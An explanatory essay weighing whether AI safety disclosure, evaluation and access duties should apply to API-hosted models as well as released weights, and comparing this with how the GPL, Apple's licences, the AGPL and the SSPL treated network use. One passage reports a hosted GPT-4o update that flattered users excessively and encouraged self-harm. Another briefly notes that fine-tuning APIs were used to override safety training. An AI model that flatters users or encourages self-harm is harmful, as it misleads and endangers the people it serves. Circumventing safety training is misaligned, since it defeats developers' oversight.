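# Should safety disclosure duties cover AI models served over an API as well as released weights?

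## Released weights, hosted models and three kinds of duty

A company that has trained an AI model can let other people use it in two main ways. It can publish the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Anyone can then download them and run the model on their own computers. Or the company can keep the weights on its own servers and let people send requests to the model over a network, usually for a fee.

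Governments have begun to require developers to test their most capable models and publish information about the risks, but they have not settled whether the same requirements should apply to both released weights and models served over an API. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit, says that published weights might call for special requirements, such as more rigorous testing before release, or might deserve special exemptions, for instance from reporting rules.

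### From fully closed to fully open

Released weights are weights that anyone can download, whether or not the training data and code come with them. Users reach a hosted model over a network, while its weights stay on someone else's servers. Some use a chatbot or website, and others use an application programming interface (API), which lets their own programs send requests to the model and receive answers. For example, a hospital's note-taking software can send a doctor's dictation to a hosted model through an API without the hospital holding a copy of the model.

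Several steps lie between full secrecy and full publication. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) proposed six levels of access, one of them a gradual or staged release. Bengio and colleagues list seven options, which the table below shows with their examples. The examples in the bottom row come from *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024), which names them as models more open than Meta's Llama 3.

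| Sharing option | What outsiders can do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted access | Use the model through one particular app or website | Midjourney v7 (Midjourney) |
| API access to the model | Send it requests from their own programs | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| API access to fine-tuning | Also train the hosted model further for their own needs | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
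| Weights for download | Run and alter the model on their own computers | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) |
| Weights, data and code, with limits on use | Also study and reuse the training code and data, within the licence | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Weights, data and code, with no limits on use | The same, for any purpose | OLMo (Ai2), Pythia (EleutherAI) |

The sharpest break is between fine-tuning through an API and downloading the weights. *Fine-tuning* means training a finished model further on additional data, and a customer who does it through an API changes the model's behaviour without getting a copy of it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) draws the boundary in the same place, because developers can still change safety filters, cut off access or shut the system down as long as the weights can't be downloaded. It starts its range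 with systems that a company reserves for internal use. A fully closed model may therefore be in use inside the company that made it, and some laws cover that use too.

People often call any downloadable model "open source". Bengio and colleagues prefer "open-weight" for most such models, because their developers publish neither the training code nor the data. Open source software also usually comes with a permissive licence, whereas Meta attaches restrictive conditions to its Llama models.

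A developer can move a model along this range from closed to open, but cannot close it again once the weights are out. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese developer Z.AI, a co-author of the framework, released GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, and then a wider group got access, including through an API. Z.AI published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations.

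A model can also be available both as downloadable weights and through an API. Once weights are public, any company with enough computing power can run the model on its own servers and sell access to it. Lawmakers who write a rule that sorts models into "open" and "closed" have to decide how to treat this case.

### Four parties and their controls

Four parties matter in deciding who should owe which duties. The developer trains the model. A modifier changes a model that someone else trained; *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) calls this party a "downstream developer". The host operates the servers that run the model, and may be the developer or a third party serving weights that someone else released. The user sends requests to the model, and may be an individual or a firm that has built a product on the API.

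One company often fills the first three roles for a closed model, but different organizations tend to fill them when weights are released. Meta trained Llama, for example, and the research group LMSYS fine-tuned it into a model named Vicuna. Srikumar and colleagues group GitHub, Civitai and Hugging Face together as hubs and hosting services, although GitHub shares model files, Civitai runs models for people, and Hugging Face does both. A site that only stores files is not a host in the sense used here, because nobody's requests to a model pass through it.

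Where a model runs determines who can monitor its use, update it, withdraw it and inspect its weights.

| Control | Developer keeps the weights and hosts | Third party hosts released weights | User runs a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Developer | Host | Only the user |
| Updating | Developer, for everyone at once | Host, if it adopts the fix | User, if they adopt the fix |
| Withdrawal | Developer | Host, for its own service only | Only the user |
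| Inspection of weights | Developer, and anyone it admits | Anyone, using the released files | Anyone, using the released files |

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives a longer list of what a hosting developer can do, including limiting the rate of requests, investigating abuse and revoking a customer's access. The developer can do none of these things with a copy that someone has downloaded. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it released later that year and which people were downloading more than three million times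 a month. Download sites can remove files, which Bengio and colleagues think stops many casual misusers, but a determined person can find a copy elsewhere.

The table overstates the hosting developer's power. Tse and colleagues point out that a company serving a model through an API sees little of what its customers do with the answers, and that customers have used fine-tuning APIs to override safety training in hosted models. The use of released weights can sometimes be monitored too. Srikumar and colleagues observe that a service hosting a model can watch for misuse much as the developer of a closed model can. For the many people who will never run a large model themselves, the third-party host holds most of the controls that the developer gave up.

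Inspection is the only control that more people can exercise once a model's weights are released. Some research on how models work internally requires the weights, which an ordinary API does not supply. A researcher with only an API has black-box access, meaning that they can send inputs and see outputs. Having the weights gives them white-box access, which lets them examine and alter the model's internal activity.

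All of these duties are harder to assign when someone other than the developer modifies the model. Williams and colleagues say that a modifier can raise the risk by making the model more capable or by weakening its safeguards, which can happen by accident. Modifiers often know too little about the original model to judge the effect of their changes, and the developer cannot foresee every change. EU rules deal with part of this problem. According to Tse and colleagues, a modifier legally becomes a "provider" of a general-purpose model once the changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

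### Transparency, evaluation and access

"Safety disclosure" covers several obligations that a lawmaker could impose separately. One is a transparency duty, which requires publishing information about a model's risks, tests and safeguards. California enacted such a duty in September 2025 as Senate Bill 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The law covers "frontier" models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. By the day it deploys such a model, the developer must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

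An evaluation duty is a duty to test a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour, or to have someone else test it. Williams and colleagues cite one in Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to perform model evaluations. This is the Act's category for models that could do widespread harm. Tse and colleagues note that the requirement also covers models in this category released under open licences.

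An access duty is a duty to let outside researchers, auditors or officials examine the model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) discusses one such proposal, a "safe harbor" that would protect independent testers acting in good faith. Most major models are available to researchers in some form, but companies' terms of service often forbid safety research, and researchers who report a flaw risk losing their accounts or facing legal action. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbor. A law that granted it would oblige companies to tolerate examination they can now refuse. Released weights ease the problem because a researcher with a copy has no account to lose, but Casper and colleagues report that some major developers of open-weight models also put legal or technical obstacles in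 the way of safety testing.

A developer can meet one duty while having no obligation under another. For example, the California transparency report must cover the involvement of outside evaluators, but a company that involved none could satisfy this requirement by saying so.

Every duty also needs a trigger, the act that makes it apply. Possible triggers include handing over a copy of the model, offering it as a service, and using it inside the company. Under Senate Bill 53, a public report is due on deployment, which the statute defines as making a model available to third parties for purposes including use, modification and copying. "Use" covers an API and "copying" covers released weights, so both trigger the same duty. Giving someone the model mainly so that they can evaluate it does not count as deployment. Internal use triggers a different duty: large developers must send the state's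 Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use, normally every three months, and the public does not see it. A similar dispute about triggers in software dates from about 1999 and concerns copyleft licences, which let anyone use and change a program if they pass on its source code and the same rights. The dispute is over whether running a program as a network service should be treated like handing out copies.

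### The model itself and facts about it

Publishing a model's weights is different from publishing safety information about it, though the two are easily confused. People who have the weights can run, change and test the model, as they could an ordinary program if they had its source code. But they cannot tell from the weights what the developer's own tests found, which risks it considered before release, or what incidents it has learned of since. Safety information consists of facts like these, and a developer can publish it without releasing any weights.

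In practice, releasing a model's weights and disclosing information about it go together only loosely. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their main models. The five companies that released the weights of those models averaged about 50, against roughly 35 for the eight that kept their weights closed. Among the five, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, with IBM alone at 95, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential publishers of weights, averaged 30 and all scored below the closed companies' average. The comparison rests on very few companies, and the index covers matters such as data sources and energy use as well as safety.

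Casper and colleagues read the developers' technical reports for ten widely downloaded families of open-weight models from 2025, looking for five kinds of safeguard. Six reports mentioned selecting training data for safety. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing what the model could do after someone had tampered with it, and none mentioned a staged release. Casper and colleagues caution that developers may have taken precautions without writing about them, but a reader of the reports could not have known. Practice can also change quickly. Z.AI's report on GLM-4.5 mentioned none of the five safeguards, but a year later the company publicly explained its staged release of GLM-5.3.

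Wan and colleagues found that companies with closed models, by contrast, commonly publish their evaluation results but give too little detail for outsiders to reproduce them. If the weights are released, outsiders can at least run new tests and compare the results with the developer's claims.

Lawmakers have sometimes treated the release of a model's weights as a substitute for disclosure. Bommasani and colleagues report that the EU's AI Act exempts open models from its transparency obligations unless they pose systemic risk, partly because openness brings some transparency. Their review found that developers who release weights disclose more on average, but that releasing weights does not guarantee greater disclosure.

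### Four positions

The dispute is over whether the duties to publish, to test and to admit outside examiners should depend on how a model reaches its users. Some argue that a developer should owe the same duties whether it releases a model's weights or hosts the model, because the public is exposed to it either way. Others argue that released weights need different duties, because nobody can recall a published copy and anyone can alter or inspect it. Supporters of structured access, which means letting people use a model through a controlled interface instead of giving them a copy, want developers to keep the most dangerous models hosted and to give outside examiners a right to study them. A fourth view is that duties should begin before release, when a developer trains a powerful model or starts to use it internally, since some of the risk is present before any outsider has access.

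## How copyleft licences came to treat network use

The Free Software Foundation (FSF), a US charity founded in 1985, campaigns for people's freedom to run, study, change and share the software they use. Its main legal tool is the GNU General Public License (GPL), a copyleft licence first published in 1989 and revised in 1991 and 2007. Anyone who copies or changes a program released under the GPL has to follow its terms, which place duties on people who hand out copies but not on people who run the program as a service. From 1999 onwards, several other licences differed on which uses carry these duties.

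### The GPL's trigger

Programmers write software as source code, which people can read and edit. Computers usually run a translated form called object code, which is very hard for a person to understand or alter. The GPL's copyleft duties apply to anyone who gives someone else a copy of a program it covers.

Under version 3 of the GPL, "conveying" a program triggers this duty. To convey a program is to do anything that enables other people to make or receive copies of it. This excludes "mere interaction with a user through a computer network" if no copy is transferred. The Free Software Foundation's *GNU Affero General Public License version 3* (2007) uses the same definition.

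Suppose a company takes a GPL-covered photo editor, improves it and lets the public use it through a website. Visitors upload their pictures and download the results, but the program stays on the company's server. Because no visitor receives a copy, the company can keep its improvements secret, however many people use them.

The FSF chose to impose duties only on people who gave out copies, because it holds that anyone should be free to modify a program and use the result privately without telling anybody. In *Private Changes in Free Software Copyleft Licenses*, the lawyer Kyle Mitchell (2018) treats this as a fifth freedom beside the four on the FSF's official list, which are to run a program, to study and change it, to share exact copies, and to share modified versions. The FSF extends the right to organizations, so a company can use its own version throughout the business without releasing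 it.

Version 2 of the GPL protected private changes less clearly than the FSF intended. Its duties began when someone "distributed" a program, and Mitchell points out that a manager can sensibly talk about distributing software within a company. On that reading, employees who received a modified copy could have demanded the source code. Version 3 lets people make and run a modified program without conditions as long as they do not convey it. It also lets a company give copies to contractors who modify or run the program only on its behalf and under its control, so the company can rent a server without having to give anyone the source code. This exception for contractors resembles the one in California's Senate Bill 53 for models handed over for evaluation.

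In September 2005, an interviewer asked Richard Stallman, who began the free software movement, about companies such as Google that used GPL-covered code to offer services on the web. Stallman answered that running a program on a public server "is not distribution; it is public use". The GPL had treated public use the same way as private use, and Stallman was considering whether version 3 should treat it differently.

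Readers of LWN's 2005 news item *RMS: The GNU GPL Is Here to Stay* disagreed about who the "user" of a web service is. One argued that a company running modified GPL software is exercising the freedoms the licence gives it, and that nobody else loses any. Another replied that a person who visits Google uses the software on Google's servers but has none of the four freedoms. A third imagined a website that could either send its code to the visitor's browser or run the same code on its own machines. The visitor would notice no difference, but the GPL would apply only if the site sent the code. People who can either download an AI model or query it through an API are in much the same position as that visitor.

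The movement's second argument was that programmers can lose the benefit of other people's improvements. The GNU Project's *Why the Affero GPL* describes a developer, D, who modifies someone else's free program. If D releases the new version, the original author can obtain its source code and adopt the changes. But if the program is mainly useful on servers, D may run the new version there and never release a copy, so the original author doesn't receive the changes.

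Neither argument is about danger to other people, the usual reason for requiring AI developers to disclose safety information. The software dispute is more useful for showing which events can trigger a duty and what each choice leaves out.

### Apple's licence and the right to keep changes private

In March 1999, Apple released part of its Mac operating system under version 1.0 of the Apple Public Source License, whose main duties applied much more widely than the GPL's. Under the text preserved in ScanCode LicenseDB, a catalogue of software licences, those duties began when someone "deployed" the code, either by distributing it or by using it inside a business for anything other than research and development. A company that changed the code and ran the result only on its own employees' computers therefore had to publish its changes.

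The FSF refused to recognize this as a free software licence and gave its reasons in *The Problems with older versions of the Apple Public Source License (APSL)*. Under the heading "Disrespect for privacy", it objected that people could not keep a modified version for their own purposes without publishing the changes. Anyone who used or released a modified version also had to notify Apple, unless they were only doing research and development. Apple could withdraw permission whenever someone alleged that the code infringed a patent or copyright. The FSF considered any one of these flaws enough to disqualify the licence.

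The FSF also objected to Apple setting conditions on merely running a program. As the FSF understood US copyright law, copyright owners did not have that power in most circumstances. It feared that if Apple's claim to that power were accepted, a failed attempt at a free software licence would extend the reach of copyright.

Apple kept the wide definition of "deploy" in version 1.1, from April 1999. Version 1.2, from January 2001, exempted personal use, but not anything a person did as an employee, contractor or agent of an organization (Apple, 2001). A company that deployed modified code had to keep the source code of its changes publicly available for as long as it used the code, and for at least twelve months. The FSF thought version 1.2 had fixed two of the three flaws, but rejected the licence again because organizations still had to publish versions they used only internally.

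Apple's lawyers then worked with the FSF on version 2.0, in which Apple (2003) replaced "deploy" with "externally deploy". A company externally deploys code when it makes the code available to someone outside the organization or uses it to provide a service to an outside client through electronic communication. A company that externally deploys its changes can choose between giving the source code to the people it serves and publishing it to everyone. Companies under common control count as one, so a service that one subsidiary provides to another is internal.

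The FSF accepted version 2.0 as a free software licence. In *FSF's Opinion of the Apple Public Source License (APSL) 2.0*, it argued that software freedom belongs primarily to users, and that web applications were changing how people use software. It thought the new definition protected people who used web applications "without unduly hindering the users' privacy".

Within days, a contributor to a mailing list of Debian, a volunteer project that distributes free software, objected to Apple's new licence. *Re: APSL 2.0* (2003) quoted the FSF's own statement that people should be free to use private changes without mentioning them. The writer complained that this freedom was "now only useful to hermits and leeches", because anyone who offered a service to others would lose it. The writer also warned that if Debian accepted the licence, it would have no grounds to refuse a future GPL with a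 similar clause.

The two sides agreed that people should be able to keep private changes to themselves, but disagreed about which changes counted as private. The FSF now held that a change stops being private once outsiders use the modified program, even if they never receive a copy. Use within an organization remained exempt.

### The Affero licence of 2002

The FSF had already supported a different rule for network services by the time it accepted Apple's version 2.0. Affero, a San Francisco company, had built a service that let members of online communities reward each other's contributions with feedback and donations to causes they supported. Users could download the service's complete source code from every screen. Affero wanted to release the software under a copyleft licence, but the GPL would have let another company remove the download feature and run the result as its own service.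 In the Free Software Foundation's *FSF Announces Support of the Affero GPL, First Copyleft License for Web* (2002), Affero's president, Henri Poole, asked for a licence that would "weld the virtual door open".

With the FSF's permission, Affero (2002) took version 2 of the GPL and added one clause, 2(d). It covered programs that were meant to interact with users over a network and already let those users request the source code. Anyone who modified such a program had to keep this feature and let all users of the new version request "immediate transmission by HTTP" (the protocol web browsers use to fetch pages) of its source code. The clause did not apply to programs without the feature, so each author could choose whether it applied by including the feature or leaving it out.

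Two days after the announcement, Cavalier (2002), in *Affero GPL. Big loophole?*, pointed out that the clause required people to offer an opportunity to request the source code but did not clearly require them to send it. A later mailing-list message, *The Affero GPL (AGPL)*, objected that the clause tied every modified version to HTTP, so someone who adapted the program for a network that did not use it might be unable to comply.

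The FSF said in 2002 that it was considering the clause for version 3 of the GPL. Affero planned for this by letting people move their modified programs from its licence to the new GPL if it contained substantially equivalent terms.

### The dispute over GPL version 3

Stallman's 2005 plan followed the Affero model. If a program already had a command for downloading its source code, anyone who modified the program would have to keep the command working. The rule would not have affected existing software, and Stallman called it tentative because the FSF had not finished studying it.

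The second public draft of GPL version 3 contained a more flexible rule, clause 7b4. It would have let authors who added code to a GPL-covered program attach to that code a requirement to provide source code to people who used a modified version over a network. The GPL itself would not have imposed this requirement.

This arrangement would have solved a compatibility problem. A copyleft licence normally requires anyone who combines its code with other code to release the whole result under the same licence, so nobody can lawfully release a program that combines code under two different licences of this kind. Clause 7b4 would have let an author add an Affero-style requirement and still share code with other GPL projects.

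The Free Software Foundation (FSF) had known that many companies using free software opposed a compulsory network-use rule. Its *GPLv3 Third Discussion Draft Rationale* (2007) records its surprise that they also opposed an optional one. Companies that sold free software to them agreed, as did some free software developers, who had ethical as well as practical objections. Some critics wrongly believed that a network requirement on one part of a program would spread to the whole. When the FSF corrected them, they objected more broadly that the GPL would no longer offer the same terms to everyone. They feared a variety of Affero-like conditions with unpredictable details and possibly serious commercial consequences.

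Clause 7b4 also disappointed many developers who wanted a network rule, because they would have preferred one in GPL version 3 that applied to every program under the licence. They had found the wording in the first draft too close to Affero's download mechanism. The FSF made it more general, but they still objected that it covered only requirements to send source code over the network and that the phrase "same network session" was technically inaccurate.

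Brett Smith of the FSF supported the clause's aim but disliked the result. *GPLv3 and Software as a Service* (Smith, March 2007) asked what would happen if someone adapted a program to communicate through a protocol not really suited to sending files, such as DNS, the internet's system for looking up addresses. Smith also worried that the clause might make the GPL compatible with licences with much more burdensome terms.

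The third draft dropped the clause. The FSF said it had made the decision "in the face of irreconcilable views" and did not think any redrafting could satisfy both groups of critics. One group wanted the GPL to do nothing about public use, and the other wanted a compulsory rule in the GPL, which the FSF considered too drastic.

The FSF decided to put the network rule in a separate licence and let programmers combine code under that licence with GPL code. In a combined program, the rule would apply only to the code under the new licence, and people who did not want the rule could remove that code. Smith thought this would also be simpler for companies, because they could avoid one licence instead of checking every GPL program for additional terms.

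Software authors could now choose whether network use would trigger a licence's duty to share source code. A legislature cannot settle a dispute over AI safety duties this way, because a statute binds developers whether or not they agree to its terms.

### Section 13 of the AGPL

On 19 November 2007 the FSF published the GNU Affero General Public License version 3 (AGPL), which it recommended for any software that people would commonly run over a network (Free Software Foundation, 2007). The AGPL repeats GPL version 3 almost word for word, but adds a paragraph in section 13 that requires people who modify a program to offer the source code of their version, free of charge, to everyone who uses it over a network.

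The duty in section 13 applies only "if you modify the Program", so someone who hosts an unmodified copy as a service has no duty under that section. When a reader of the FSF's announcement asked about this case, another correspondent answered that the original program's download button would still be there. That is true only if the original author included one, and Mitchell notes in *Reading AGPL* that the licence does not require it. A visitor to a blog running unmodified software might have no way of learning which program it runs or where to find the source code.

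Mitchell identifies a second gap, which appears when one person modifies the program and another operates it. Suppose a programmer adds a feature to an AGPL-covered blogging program and gives a copy, with its source code, to a friend, who uses it to run a public blog. Because the friend hasn't modified the program, they can argue that section 13 doesn't require them to offer the source code to the blog's readers. The AGPL's preamble describes a duty on "the operator of a network server", but Mitchell doubts that a court would follow it over the more specific wording of section 13. A safety rule for AI models that was triggered only by modification would similarly miss a company that hosts someone else's released weights unchanged.

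The FSF could have placed the duty directly on anyone who operates a network service. Mitchell suspects that it chose not to because it did not want to concede that a copyright licence can restrict how people use software. Copyright plainly gives an author control over copying and modification. The FSF regards the freedom to run a program for any purpose as the first of its four freedoms, and it had criticized Apple for setting conditions on running a program. Mitchell argues that US law has since moved towards allowing such conditions, and that courts have been willing to enforce the GPL as a contract as well as a copyright licence.

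The Open Software License 3.0, written by the lawyer Larry Rosen, covers network use directly by treating any "external deployment" as distribution. This term includes making the original program or a modified version available to outsiders over a network, so the licence also covers the unmodified copy that section 13 leaves out.

The AGPL requires the offer of source code to reach "all users interacting with it remotely through a computer network". Many people who commented on the first draft worried that this would cover far more than web pages, including programs' automatic requests to mail and web servers. The FSF replied in *Rationale for the second draft of the GNU Affero GPL version 3* (brett, 2007) that it intended this broad reading. Some game developers, for example, wanted a licence that would keep both the server and the players' software free. The FSF also expected people to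 invent new ways of interacting with software, and it feared that a list of covered methods would leave loopholes or become obsolete. Developers who found the rule unsuitable for a mail or web server could use the ordinary GPL.

Francesco Poli (2007) thought in *Last call draft of AGPL v3* that this left the word "user" without a clear limit. Opening a web page involves the web application, the server program that delivers the page, the operating system beneath it and the routers that carry the traffic. Poli asked which of these the visitor was using, and whether a person who received only an "access denied" message was a user. The final licence does not define the term.

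In the second draft, the FSF added that people must make the offer "prominently". The source code must be easy to find, but they do not have to ensure that every user takes a copy. The FSF suggests a "Source" link in a web application's interface. The final text drops Affero's reference to HTTP and accepts any "standard or customary means" of copying software from a network server. Poli still saw a restriction on use, because anyone running a modified version might have to pay for a server to supply the source code.

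Users receive the "Corresponding Source", which is all the code needed to build, install, run and modify the program, including the scripts that control these steps and any libraries the program is designed to require. It excludes standard parts of the operating system and general-purpose tools. Under section 13, the offer must also include any code under GPL version 3 that has been combined with the program. Otherwise, a company could put its improvements in a separate library and withhold them.

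Some modern services are hard to fit into this definition. Mitchell asks whether the Corresponding Source of a service made of many small programs that call one another over a network includes all of them or only the one licensed under the AGPL. In 2005, an LWN reader raised a related problem about online games whose characters and objects are small programs stored in a database. A full copy of the database would expose players' passwords and personal information, while a partial copy might leave out the changes that mattered.

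### Control of someone else's server

Stallman recommends the AGPL for programs often run on servers, but does not think it gives the servers' users control of their computing. In *Who Does That Server Really Serve?*, he argues that publishing a server's source code frees its operator, not its users. A user can study the code and perhaps set up another server with it. But the operator still decides which software runs on the original server and can change it without telling anyone, and users have to send in their data to get any result.

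Stallman's objection covers only what he calls "service as a software substitute". A service falls into this category if a person with the right free software, enough computing power and all the necessary data could do the same job without communicating with anyone else's computer. Translation can be done this way, so a person who uses someone else's translation server gives up control of their own computing. Buying something from a shop is outside the category because the shop has to be involved. By the same test, asking a hosted AI model to translate a letter is using a service as a software substitute.

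The GNU Project does not think any licence condition would solve this problem. Even if an operator publishes one program's source code, users do not learn what other software on the server may be examining or changing their data. The project also thinks it would be hard to legally define which services replace software that users could run themselves. It therefore advises people to refuse such services and run their own copies of free programs. It accepts renting a server if the customer controls the software on it.

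In *Avoiding AGPL Abuse*, a draft from 2024, Alexandre Oliva applies the same principle to defend some server operators. The example is a shipping company whose website calculates routes, prices and delivery dates. Oliva considers this the company's own computing, even though customers enter the details of their parcels. If the company modified an AGPL-covered program for this purpose, it would have to offer its private improvements to those customers, and would lose a freedom that Oliva thinks it deserves as the real user. Oliva would like a licence whose terms depended on whose computing a program does, but sees no reliable way to write one, and instead asks copyright holders not to enforce the network rule against such companies.

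A group that met at the FSF on 16 March 2008 took a more accommodating view of network services. In the P2P Foundation's *Franklin Street Statement on Freedom and Network Services*, the group acknowledged that such services can be easier to set up than software on a person's own machine and better for working together. It called free software combined with free data "a good starting-point". It encouraged developers to use the AGPL, and asked service providers to release their own changes and let users take their data away in usable formats. Users who disliked a service could then modify or replicate it elsewhere without losing their data.

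The group still advised people to consider carefully whether to use someone else's computer at all. Its proposals make it easier to leave a service, whereas Stallman is concerned with what the operator can do while people are still using it. The proposals were also voluntary. Four years later, Sepp Hasslberger judged that little had happened compared with the growth of commercial services, in a comment reproduced by the P2P Foundation.

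### One firm under four licences

Suppose a firm takes an accounting program and modifies it. It can (a) let only its employees use the new version, over the office network, (b) keep the new version on its own servers and let outside customers use it over the internet, or (c) give customers copies to run themselves. The table shows who is entitled to the source code under each licence, leaving aside smaller duties such as copyright notices.

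| Licence | (a) Internal use | (b) Hosting for customers | (c) Distributing copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPL version 3 | Nobody | Nobody | People who receive copies |
| AGPL version 3 | Employees who use it over the network | Customers who use it over the network | People who receive copies, and anyone who uses the modified version over a network |
| Apple 1.2 | The public | The public | The public |
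| Apple 2.0 | Nobody | The customers or the public, as the firm chooses | People who receive copies or the public, as the firm chooses |

Section 13 of the AGPL makes no exception for employees, so on a literal reading the firm must offer the source code to employees who use the program over a network, but not to the public. If each employee ran the program on their own computer and nobody used it over a network, section 13 would require no offer. Apple 1.2 would exempt internal use only if the firm was doing research and development.

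The licences also differ in how much source code the firm must supply. The GPL and the AGPL require the source code of the whole modified program. Apple's licences require only the firm's modifications to Apple's code, and the firm can combine that code with separate files it keeps secret. For this reason the FSF does not regard even Apple 2.0 as a true copyleft licence.

If the firm had hosted the accounting program without changing it, none of the GPL, the AGPL and Apple 2.0 would require it to offer customers the source code. However, if the firm deployed the program only in executable form, Apple 2.0 would require it to include a prominent notice explaining where to get the source code.

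## What became of network copyleft, and how AI licences count hosting

From November 2007, any author who wanted network users to receive source code could choose the AGPL, but few did at first. *AGPL* (2009), an article by the software industry analyst firm RedMonk, reported that 102,645 projects listed in Ohloh, a directory of free software projects, used the GPL, 110 used the AGPL, and 49 used version 3 of the AGPL. Authors' preferences don't explain the whole gap, because in 2008 Google refused to host AGPL projects on Google Code, its site for publishing software. *Google's Festering Problem with the AGPL* (Asay, 2008) called this policy a betrayal of open source principles.

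The number of AGPL projects grew over the next decade. Synopsys, which audits companies' code for licence problems, counted about 1,000 in its early research and about 8,000 when it later repeated the count. Its auditors found AGPL code in about 10% of the 1,100 codebases they examined in 2016, and almost always considered it a problem. A fairly small number of projects had therefore reached many companies.

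The newest broad figures describe copyleft licences as a group. *The Prevalence and Impact of Licenses in Open Software Projects* (Jahanshahi, Vasilescu and Mockus, 2026) covers 131 million public projects, 83% of which had no licence. Of the licensed projects, about 15% used copyleft licences of the GPL type and about 70% used permissive licences, which let people reuse code in closed products. Only about 8% of projects that chose copyleft later dropped it, but fewer new projects were choosing it. RedMonk's *The State of Open Source Licensing in 2026* (2026) notes a possible reversal on the code-sharing site GitHub, where the permissive share fell from 82% in 2022 to 73% in 2025. But the sample had also shrunk oddly, and data on published software packages showed no such shift.

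The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a nonprofit that approves open source licences, published page views for each licence in *Top Open Source licenses in 2025*, which give a rough idea of current interest in the AGPL. The AGPL's page had about 20,000 views, against 55,000 for GPL version 3 and 1.53 million for the permissive MIT licence. People may read a licence because they want to avoid it, so page views are weak evidence of use.

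### Bans and paid exceptions

Google's *AGPL Policy* forbids engineers to use AGPL code because people use the company's main products, such as Search, Gmail and Maps, over a network. Google fears that if an engineer accidentally built AGPL code into one of these products, it would have to publish that product's complete source code, even though no user receives a copy. The possible loss is so large that the company bans the code everywhere, and employees need permission even to install an AGPL program on a work laptop. Yahoo also bars AGPL code by default, though Yahoo's *The AGPL license* mentions a few approved exceptions.

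DeVault (2020), in *The falsehoods of anti-AGPL propaganda*, accused Google of spreading a largely unfounded fear and argued that most people can comply easily. The disagreement is partly about how much code section 13 covers. In a mailing-list exchange with Richard Fontana of the software company Red Hat, recorded in Fontana (2014), Tom Marble listed three possible readings. Under the first, an operator owes users the source code of everything on the server and on any other machines the server contacts to provide the service. Under the second, the operator owes the source code of everything on the server that helps to provide the service. Under the third, the operator owes only the source code that the GPL would have covered if the operator had handed out copies. Marble doubted that any of the three was exactly right.

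Fontana favours a narrow reading of the AGPL and doubts that the companies that banned it seriously believed the broadest one. Fontana (2024), in *What's wrong with the AGPL?*, recalled that other companies found the AGPL no harder to comply with than GPL version 2, apart from some practical details of supplying source code. Fontana also thought the few community projects using the AGPL had never followed its source code rules rigorously.

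A company can sometimes pay to use an AGPL program without the duty, because the copyright owner can offer the same code under two licences, one free of charge with copyleft conditions and the other for a fee without them. In *The AGPL license*, the company Power tells its engineers to view AGPL code as "the bait to a commercial option". Google notes that it may have alternative licences for some AGPL programs.

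A company that sells exceptions to a free licence earns more if customers are afraid of the licence. In an article published by SonarSource, the lawyer Luis Villa observed that such a company has an incentive to let its sales staff spread fear, and little reason to explain what the licence means. But MongoDB, which makes a widely used database, originally published guidance telling customers how to connect their own applications to the database without having to disclose them. According to Synopsys, companies then changed their policies from never using AGPL code to never using it "except for MongoDB".

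### The SSPL and the cloud companies

Reassurance made MongoDB's software easier to adopt, but it also gave users less reason to pay for an exception. Cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) could also take customers from open source database developers by running the same software as a paid service. The AGPL did not stop them, because it required a cloud company to share its modifications to the database but let it keep the rest of its systems secret.

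Fontana recalls that MongoDB tried to solve this by publishing a new interpretation of the AGPL that extended the duty to all the software a provider ran around the database. Many people in the free software community condemned it, and MongoDB backed down. A few months later, in 2018, it wrote the same idea into a new licence, the Server Side Public License (SSPL). Section 13 of the SSPL requires anyone who offers the program as a service to publish the source code of all the software behind that service, including the software that manages it. A cloud company might therefore have to publish tools that it also uses to run its other products.

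MongoDB asked the OSI to approve the SSPL, then withdrew the request when it became clear that the OSI would refuse. The OSI's board explained its objection in *The SSPL is Not an Open Source License* (January 2021). An open source licence must allow people to use a program in any field of endeavour, and the board thought the SSPL broke this rule because companies adopted it to restrict cloud providers. According to *SSPL is a free license* (rqosa, 2025), Bruce Perens, the OSI criteria's main author, had also argued in 2019 that the licence broke the rule against restricting other software. Fontana agrees with Perens on this point. The GPL licences do not extend copyleft to a separate program merely because it sits beside a GPL program, and Fontana thinks the same limit applies to section 13 of the AGPL.

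Mitchell (2021) disagreed with the OSI. In *Righteous, Expedient, Wrong*, he thought the board's criticism of Elastic, the search software company that had most recently adopted the SSPL, failed. But companies did use the SSPL differently from the AGPL. Villa quotes the programmer Matthew Garrett as saying that many AGPL projects will not sell a licence exception at any price, but that this is true of no SSPL project.

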